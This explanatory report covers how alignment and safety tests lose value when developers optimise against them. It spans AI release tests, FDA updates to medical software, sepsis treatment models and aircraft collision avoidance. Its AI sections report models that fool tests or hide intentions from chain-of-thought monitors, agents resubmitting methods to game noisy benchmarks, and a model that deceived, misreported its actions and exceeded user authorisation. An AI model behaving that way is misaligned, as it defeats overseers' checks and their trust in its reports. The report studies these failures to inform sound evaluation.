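The developer could pick an idea at random, train a model, and run the test once at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea. Of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. Since 18% of models pass, it takes about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes.

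Alternatively, the developer could make the training objective penalize models that fail the test. Training changes a model in many small steps that each improve its score. For a misaligned model, the easiest improvement is probably a small change that fools the test. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%. MacDermott acknowledged that this figure is a judgment, not a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure which path training will take.

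The 50% figure does follow from the assumptions. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen idea produces a model that passes. The developer accepts an aligned model on attempt k if the first k − 1 models fail and the next is aligned and passes. Adding up these probabilities over all attempts gives

Pr( accepted model is aligned ) = Pr( aligned and passes ) × ( 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … )

The sum in brackets equals 1/p, so the result is Pr( aligned and passes ) ÷ p, which is the definition of Pr( aligned | passes ). The developer uses the test only to choose which models to keep, so it has no effect on how the next one turns out. Training on the test changes the models, so the 90% figures, which described models trained without it, may no longer hold.

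MacDermott illustrated the difference with two people who each want to give a fortune to a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and whoever succeeds probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so people who don't speak French look up the translation.

This is still far from a safety guarantee. Only 10% of misaligned models pass, but half of the models that pass are misaligned, because δ doesn't limit that share. Retrying also raises the chance of ending up with a misaligned model, from 9% for a developer who stops after one attempt to 50% for one who continues until a model passes.

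### When retrying helps less

The result depends heavily on the quality of the ideas and the test. With the same test but only one good idea in a hundred, about 8% of accepted models would be aligned. MacDermott conceded that the figure would fall to 2% if aligned models were also only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass.

His calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. That is doubtful, because the same research community thinks of most of them and tries them on similar models with similar data. MacDermott gave no figures for ideas that succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, while the test's mistakes remain independent from one model to the next.

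| Maximum attempts | Accepted model aligned, independent ideas | Accepted model aligned, all ideas work or none | No model accepted, all ideas work or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 21% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 10% | 0% |

With unlimited attempts, some model eventually passes whether or not the developer's ideas are any good, so an eventual pass is not evidence that the model is aligned. The developer can learn more by counting the failures before the pass. In this extreme case, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%.

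The truth is probably between these extremes. Retrying is most useful when some ideas work and others don't, and the developer tries ideas that really differ. Repeated failures of similar ideas are a reason to abandon the approach.

### Tests that are better used in training

One reply to MacDermott is that training on a test can make more models aligned. As calculated earlier, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. In MacDermott's example, this gives 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test will usually lower this ratio, perhaps to 1, making the test useless, but it may also improve the odds before the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a better chance of getting an aligned model than by retrying, even if the test became useless, and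 would need one run instead of an average of 5.6. If the ratio fell only to 2, raising the share to just over a third would be enough to beat retrying.

Whether training on a test raises that share depends on the test and when the developer uses it. Early in training, a model may not be able to fake good behaviour, so rewarding that behaviour might shape what the model comes to value. Later, the same reward might only teach it to pretend. Some tests would do damage at any stage. For example, penalising models for admitting mistakes would favour models that hide them, and passing could become evidence of misalignment.

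Some evidence suggests that training on good behaviour can have broad effects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, researchers at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered deception, flattery and other problems. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on unrelated tests, such as those for *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. These results support the reply, although better benchmark scores don't show how many models would be aligned by MacDermott's standard.

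The best use of the test also depends on how many training runs a developer can afford. A developer who can afford only one has an 18% chance of getting a model that passes. If the model fails and the developer releases it anyway, it has about a 1% chance of being aligned. For this developer, making the first model more likely to be aligned may be worth more than keeping the test held out.

Developers can train on some alignment tests and hold others back, but the held-out tests are useful only if they catch models that have learned to fool the ones used in training. One could test this directly by training a model against one of several misbehaviour detectors, then measuring how much less often the other detectors catch the misbehaviour that remains.

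### Learning from failed models

After a failure, developers also study what went wrong and try something that seems more likely to pass, so they optimise against the test indirectly even if it never enters the training objective. MacDermott accepted this but thought it was much closer to random retrying than to direct training. Six pass/fail results give a developer very little information about how to fool a test, whereas direct training uses the score at every step. But as with any reuse of a test, detailed reports on each failure give far more information than a pass or fail.

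How a developer responds to a failed test matters more than whether they learn from it. Dropping an idea that keeps producing bad models improves the odds for the next attempt, but patching the failed model may not. Suppose the developer patches every model that fails in MacDermott's example, and half of them then pass without any change in whether they are aligned. Of 100 models, 9.5 aligned and 49.5 misaligned ones would pass, so 16% of passing models would be aligned, compared with 50% without patching.

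Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied this kind of indirect optimisation on a large scale. For each of ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks, which it used to choose its next method. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program checked their code for benchmark data.

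The study also used two kinds of held-out evaluation. One was a benchmark for each problem that the agents never saw or heard of. For all ten problems, the method that scored best on the other benchmarks also beat the untrained model on this one. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen in about one in 1,000 studies.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Because the benchmark was now part of the selection, they tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which another AI system puts the model in difficult situations over several turns of conversation. They had not used the audit results to select anything in these experiments. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem and length of conversation.

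These results suggest that optimising against tests can improve behaviour beyond those tests. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. That fits MacDermott's worry about a single test that is easy to game, and it suggests that several different tests are harder to game.

The winning scores on the agents' own benchmarks are less reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it is biased upwards. Some agents exploited this noise. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers found among 1,601 methods, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three, but none became the reported method.

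In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, chose training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri to guide its search, so the 65% is not a score on a held-out test.

People can build a held-out benchmark only when they know what to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. AI agents doing such research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had succeeded, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive them.

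### Signals kept out of training

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Monitors can check it for signs of bad intentions. Researchers have found in experiments that models trained against such monitors can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

OpenAI therefore advises developers not to show a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score its work during reinforcement learning. Graders without access to the reasoning can't reward the model for making it look harmless. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the guidelines containing this advice, which OpenAI published on September 29, 2026.

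The same guidelines do recommend training against some other signals, such as models exploiting flaws in their training environments. They also say developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI thus uses some signs of misbehaviour in training and reserves others for monitoring, much as the reply to MacDermott suggests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or releases the finished model.

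Keeping a signal out of training is also an engineering problem. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the reasoning of some recent models during reinforcement learning, though it found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The incident shows that developers who prohibit the use of a signal in training also need to check that their training software follows the rule.

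A signal can also influence training without being part of the reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This influences the model much less than rewarding it for avoiding those signs would. But if researchers keep modifying runs until the signs disappear, their absence becomes weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

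### Release tests and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI now tests models at several stages. According to its safety overview, GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release.

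Several tests can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. In MacDermott's example, a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the aligned share of accepted models from 50% to 90%, though getting a model through both would take about 11 runs on average. If the second test missed exactly the same misaligned models as the first, the share would stay at 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a release test can stop a major product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over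 safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

The model had improved in other ways. Jain said it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. With a weighted score, enough improvement there could have offset more deception, but OpenAI treated safety as a separate requirement. The outcome was equivalent to No Solution Found, and the existing models stayed in use.

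This case is more informative than a release in which the model passes, because it shows that a model the company wanted to sell can fail the test. It doesn't show how often a misaligned model would pass, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused much harm.

Unlike the developer in MacDermott's example, OpenAI also didn't discard the model. It plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for future versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That is reasonable, given what such a model costs, but it resembles patching more than random retrying. If a later version passes the same tests, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned what those tests measure. Tests not used in the diagnosis or the further training would help distinguish between these explanations.

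Developers can also apply a test before they start an expensive training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. OpenAI says it restarted the run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. Testing smaller runs first can prevent an expensive failure, but their good behaviour is evidence about the large run only if alignment doesn't get worse with more training.

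### Whether these tests state an error level

OpenAI's accounts of its alignment measurements and its release decision don't state an error level (a limit on the probability of approving a misaligned model), nor do the press reports on its training guidelines. Jain referred to a "bar" but gave no number for it. *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. OpenAI says it combines all this evidence to assess risk, and that exhaustive testing is impossible.

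Chen and colleagues used a statistical threshold only to check that training hadn't damaged a model's general abilities. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any ability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's interval. This reverses the burden of proof used in a safety test, because a method passes unless there is strong evidence of damage. On a 500-question benchmark where the original model scored 60%, a method could lower the score by more than 8 percentage points and still pass.

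In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. This relative comparison is good evidence of improvement on those tasks, but it doesn't show that either model's rate was acceptable.

The closest equivalent to an error level would be a quantitative *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has written that such an argument should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying an AI system, though it considered a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible. OpenAI has begun introducing safety cases, but describes them as an aspiration and says it is hard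 to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Outside assessors may at least make the tests easier to judge. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' controls, according to the terms of its agreement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's work is directly relevant to MacDermott's argument, because a test is worth less if training has rewarded models for getting around it.

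A company could already state an error level for a narrower claim, such as that a model misreports its actions in fewer than 0.1% of tasks of a certain kind. If it planned to test up to five versions on the same held-out tasks, reveal only whether each passed, and keep the total error level at 0.05, each version would have to complete 4,603 independent tasks without misreporting. That is far fewer than 54,000. It is harder to find a judge that reliably detects misreporting and to make sure the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

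## Use in medicine

Hospitals already use AI software that reads scans, raises alarms and flags patients who may be getting worse. Programs that learn which treatment to give are at an earlier stage, and researchers have tested them mostly on old records. Makers update deployed software repeatedly, so small losses in performance can add up even if every update passes its test. For programs that choose treatments, the difficulty is getting a trustworthy estimate of harm at all.

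### Planned updates to approved software

For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval, and reviewed significant updates separately. A December 2022 law allows a maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another review. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 edition covers the same three parts in detail.

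| Topic | What the maker should specify in advance |
|---|---|
| Modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will apply them |
| Test data | Records independent of the training data, representative of the intended patients, generally from different sites, and out of the developers' reach |
| Acceptance criteria | The study design, measures, statistical tests and pass mark for each change |
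| Failed updates | A commitment to record the failure and not release the change |
| Rollback | Whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version |

The FDA raises rollback only as a question for manufacturers to consider, "if applicable". This is weaker than the validated rollback described earlier, which requires an old version to pass the current tests before anyone relies on it.

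One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Under the plan, the maker can retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (here, the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original version's. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, but can't add this claim under the plan because the plan doesn't include a method for testing such predictions. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings changes how the right answers for the test cases are determined, and so loses the exemption for a planned update.

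These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how well plans work in practice. For real devices, the FDA recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance an update must reach. But makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outsiders may not be able to learn the exact margin.

The guidance itself isn't binding. An authorised plan has more force, because releasing a significant change that departs from it generally breaks the law.

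The FDA does not limit how many times test data can be reused, but it asks device makers who plan to reuse data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. It also sets no overall error rate for the updates a device receives over its lifetime, so the risk of approving a bad update grows with each test.

A maker could supply the missing limit fairly easily, because the plan must already state how often updates will happen. Monthly updates for five years would require 60 tests, so an overall δ of 0.05 leaves about 0.0008 for each test. The graphical procedures for test reuse would make this split less severe by recycling the error level after successes.

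The FDA also allows a maker to repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, for example, a scanner was faulty. But makers have much more reason to look for faults after a failure than after a pass, so the rule biases the results towards approval. Repeating the test on fresh data, with its own share of δ, would limit this bias.

The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments (FDA, 2026).

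### Bio-creep

Suppose a program catches 90% of strokes, and each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the previous version. After ten updates it could catch only 80%, even if every test gave the right answer. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials that allow a new drug to be slightly worse than the one it is compared with. That drug is sometimes the latest to have passed such a trial, so it may itself be slightly worse than its predecessor.

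More test data won't prevent a slightly worse update from passing. For example, suppose an update is half a point worse, the allowed loss is one point, and δ = 0.05. If the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.3 points, the update passes about half the time. With nine times as much data, it passes almost always, because its true loss is within the allowed margin.

Forbidding any loss of performance would block many useful updates, such as a version that catches slightly fewer strokes but raises far fewer false alarms. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, therefore call an update acceptable if it is worse by no more than a set margin on any measure and better on at least one. They showed that a series of such updates can still end with a model that is worse than the original on every measure.

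Their simulations used two measures, sensitivity and *specificity* (the share of healthy people the program correctly clears), with a five-point margin for each. In the first simulation, the developer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table shows final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

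| Approval policy | Steadily declining proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the latest version let performance fall by more than seven points, although the margin was five. The fall took only about nine updates in 200 rounds. Comparing updates with the original version prevented most of it. In the second simulation, however, comparing with the original let the program get worse after it had improved, because a model could be much worse than the best version so far and still beat the original.

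The last policy in the table did well in both simulations. It requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and tests it only on patients seen after the developer proposed it. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, so the chance of at least one in a window is at most 20%. A sixth policy, which regains some of its error allowance when a model proves better than earlier ones, gave nearly identical results.

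The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version. This is better than either comparison alone, but later updates can still undo improvements. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 80%, later versions reach 90%, and a new version passes each comparison if its sensitivity is no more than one percentage point lower. Eleven further updates could bring sensitivity down to 79% without failing either comparison. If each update also had to pass a comparison with every earlier version, sensitivity could never fall below 89%. The FDA also asks how makers will compare an update with "previously validated versions, including the original version", so a plan could include this stricter rule.

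The standard of comparison can also shift from one application to the next. Under one common route to market, a maker has to show that its new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA clears a later application that includes those changes, the changed version can serve as the standard for other devices. A small loss in the changed version could then become part of the standard for the next maker's device.

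#### The cost of caution

Stricter approval delays good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a model as data accumulated, and every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But sensitivity over the whole period averaged 92% when every update was approved and 83% under the strict policy, so patients would have had worse software for longer. The strict policy makes sense when bad updates are a real possibility, as they usually are, but a regulator has to weigh the protection against them against the delay in good ones.

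Feng and colleagues also concluded that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

Changing populations are harder still. In a final set of simulations, performance rose and fell over time, and each proposed model was worse than the current one on average but better at certain moments. The strict policy approved fewer than one update per run on average, but those updates still lowered average sensitivity to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with no updates. The gap was 14 points at the end, though that partly reflects where in the cycle the simulation stopped.

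*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. It looks for approval policies that still control errors when the population shifts, which matters because an update is often meant to deal with a change in patients or equipment.

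### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the right balance. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital.

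In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London presented the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from data on 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. The program divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests doses for that state.

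*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports using 80% of the data for development and 20% for validation. This resembles the two-stage pattern, but the validation counts as a safety test only if the researchers didn't also use those records to choose among several models by their confidence bounds, or corrected for doing so. Records from other hospitals can provide a cleaner test of the chosen model and show whether the result holds for different patients. But they don't solve the problems below, which affect any records in which doctors chose the doses.

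#### Why the old records can mislead

In the validation data, patients died less often when their doctors had given doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended. This doesn't show that the recommended doses were better, because patients whose doctors departed from them may have been sicker to begin with. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* nevertheless takes the result as a sign that AI dosing can far surpass the experience of human doctors.

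This effect can be large. Suppose half the patients are mild cases with 10% mortality, half are severe cases with 40% mortality, and the dose makes no difference. If doctors match the program's dose for 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, mortality will be 18% among patients who received the matching dose and 33% among the rest.

Importance sampling can correct for such differences if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices. But a doctor sees things that the database doesn't record, such as how a patient looks or responds to the first litre of fluid. Two patients assigned to the same state, out of 750, may have received different doses for that reason. The weights would then be wrong, and a confidence bound computed from them could be very narrow and still miss the true value.

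Relevant records are also scarce. When a policy recommends exactly one dose in each block, importance sampling uses only the patients whose doctors gave the recommended dose every time. Three days of treatment contain 18 blocks. If doctors chose the recommended dose 80% of the time, independently in each block, fewer than 2% of patients would match throughout. Among 3,400 patients, roughly a fifth of the AI Clinician's total, that would be about 60. If doctors chose it half the time, there would probably be none. Researchers can get a steadier estimate by making the policy partly random, but then they are testing a somewhat different policy. They can also rely more on a model of how patients respond, but then the estimate depends more on that model being accurate.

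Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, say that learned sepsis policies still face a "severe evaluation challenge". They attribute this to the limited understanding of sepsis, which makes it hard to judge treatments both during and after learning. They propose a new off-policy method that they consider more robust, though no calculation can recover information missing from the records.

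#### Work since 2018

Some of the later work comes from the AI Clinician's own developers. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including Komorowski, defined four clinical hazards in treating sepsis as part of a safety assessment of the program. Naming specific hazards lets researchers check the program for doses that doctors already know to be dangerous, without first estimating how many patients would survive under it. But a program can avoid every hazard on the list and still choose worse doses than doctors do.

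The prescribing study used 24 patient scenarios to examine how AI recommendations affect doctors' decisions. Experts picked half of the scenarios to include both cases where the program's doses were close to those in the records and cases where they differed. The treatment a patient receives depends on both the program and the doctor, so it matters whether doctors would follow bad advice. This kind of experiment can show whether they would, but it can't measure survival.

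Neither study was a trial of the AI Clinician's effect on patients' survival. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the program's advice or to usual care would not need importance weights, and doctors' unrecorded reasons would not bias the comparison, but it would have to be large. If mortality is 40% with or without the program, a trial needs about 7,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than two percentage points at δ = 0.05. If the program reduced mortality to 38%, about 1,800 in each group would be enough.

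Reviews describe the evidence as incomplete. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* says that approaches like the AI Clinician need careful validation and prospective evaluation before deployment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* accepts AI as decision support but finds that most evidence on personalised fluid treatment is retrospective and that unsupervised use will require stronger evidence.

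### What is in use today

The AI Clinician is still a research system and is not used in routine care. In their 2019 study, Thomas and colleagues used the learned insulin settings only on simulated patients. The sepsis programs that hospitals do use are mainly warning systems that alert staff when a patient may have sepsis and leave treatment decisions to them.

One of these, TREWS, was studied prospectively in more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. This is stronger evidence than a study of old records because the program was in use during the study. But staff chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, much as in the AI Clinician's data.

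The Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital that had first tested the model on a few hundred of its own sepsis cases, and required it to catch even half of them, would almost certainly have rejected it if it performed as badly there.

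## Use in aviation, driverless cars and online services

Sepsis is common enough for a hospital to test a sepsis alarm on its own cases. Fatal collisions in the air or on the road are too rare for developers to count before a release, so they test new software in simulations and on less serious events. Testing is much easier for online services, because a busy website sees thousands of outcomes an hour and its owner can quickly undo a bad release.

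### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a device that detects nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The standard device, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that TCAS gives too many needless alerts in busy airspace, and that even a small change to its rules can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began supporting a replacement, ACAS X, around 2010. The airliner version is ACAS Xa.

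An ACAS X policy is a large table. Each entry describes a situation by the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time left before they are horizontally close. The entry lists a penalty for every possible instruction, and the system picks the instruction with the lowest penalty.

A computer fills in the table backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation one step earlier, it predicts where each instruction might lead, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response. It averages the penalties for those outcomes, records the result and moves back another step. A collision carries a very large penalty, while giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a small one. With penalties of 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an instruction, the system would give an instruction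 only when doing so lowered the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. People have to choose these penalties, just as they have to choose λ in a safety penalty.

#### The risk ratio

Jet airliners now collide about once in 650 million flight hours. Showing from flights alone that a new system is at least as safe would take almost 2 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic. Testers therefore simulate encounters and count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event ends in a collision below one in ten. The main safety measure is

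risk ratio = Pr( near mid-air collision with the system ) ÷ Pr( near mid-air collision without it )

A lower risk ratio is safer. For TCAS version 7.1, a project report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a ratio of 1.59% when the pilots of both aircraft follow its instructions, or about 16 near collisions for every 1,000 that would happen without the system. The ratio is 9.61% when only one aircraft's pilots respond and 12.29% when the other aircraft doesn't have TCAS.

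These values depend on the *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they are close together. Researchers built the US models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks. To simulate an encounter, a program draws starting positions and speeds from the model, then draws each aircraft's movements step by step. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found lower risk ratios with its new US model than with a European one, so a threshold means little unless the encounter model is also specified.

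On large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Designers also have to limit needless alerts, which can make pilots distrust the system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a candidate that added instructions to change speed, which lowered the risk ratio slightly but caused many more alerts.

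#### Tuning with the encounter models

The ACAS X team spent 15 months tuning the system. They simulated encounters, studied the results, adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimiser, and simulated again. They therefore used the encounter models both to choose the final table and to test it.

A simulator can produce new random encounters for every version, so the versions aren't tuned to one fixed sample, as insulin settings are when they're retested on the same 600 days. But all the encounters come from the same model, and tuning can exploit its mistakes. If the model produced slow approaches half as often as they really occur, tuning would accept too much risk in them in exchange for fewer alerts elsewhere, and that tradeoff would look right in every new batch of encounters.

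A better test uses an encounter model that wasn't used in the tuning. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) comes close to this. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, built its model from over 12 million flight hours of European radar data and simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. In some recorded encounters, pilots were responding to TCAS. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of those responses where it had a record of them, because otherwise the simulations would have started from flights that TCAS had already made safer.

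| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS 7.1 |
|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow instructions | 16% to 24% better |
| Safety when one pilot doesn't | about 47% better |
| Total number of instructions | about 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger an instruction | 85%, compared with 97% |
| Encounters with less than five seconds' warning before an instruction, when only one aircraft has a system | 104, compared with 71 |

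In very close encounters, instructions were missing only when the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and EUROCONTROL's simulations found no loss of safety from this.

The European test was only partly independent. EUROCONTROL adapted its model from the US one, so both models could share a design mistake. The 2022 test also covered a revised algorithm and followed an earlier European validation, described in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019). If the earlier results prompted the revision, European evidence had already influenced the algorithm being tested.

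European experts had proposed acceptability thresholds years earlier, and EUROCONTROL used them as a guide. It aimed for 95% confidence in its comparisons, which it often exceeded but sometimes missed for lack of resources. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was safer than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, so ACAS Xa would have failed a rule requiring it to be at least as safe at every altitude. EUROCONTROL judged this loss acceptable because it was roughly a tenth of the overall benefit, and recommended approval.

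#### Flight tests

During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests, keeping the aircraft safely apart throughout. Even 279 successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%, which is far too loose a limit for a collision avoidance system. The flights were more useful for checking the simulators and finding faults. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its warnings and in how it tracks other aircraft. The team revised the system after both the test flights and the airline flights, so both served partly as candidate data.

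#### Certification and use

Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers agree on a technical standard before authorities certify the equipment. The US standards body, RTCA, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the FAA now has an equipment standard for it. In Europe, large aircraft have been allowed to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1 since 10 March 2025, FlightGlobal reports. The EU aviation safety agency's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) describes ACAS Xa as voluntary, so TCAS remains available as a fallback.

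Both systems broadcast a message whenever they give an instruction. Agencies collect these messages and look for faults in the software, the procedures or the pilots' training. Katz and colleagues say that such monitoring of TCAS helped the designers of ACAS X cut unwanted alerts dramatically.

Slow approval also carries risks. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board, although TCAS worked as intended. ACAS Xr, a version that will cover helicopters, could help in similar cases. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that the US National Academies called in November 2026 for faster certification of collision avoidance for helicopters. A bill in Congress has provisions on both ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026). Ryan's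 *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the House and Senate had not reconciled their competing measures by late July.

### Driverless cars

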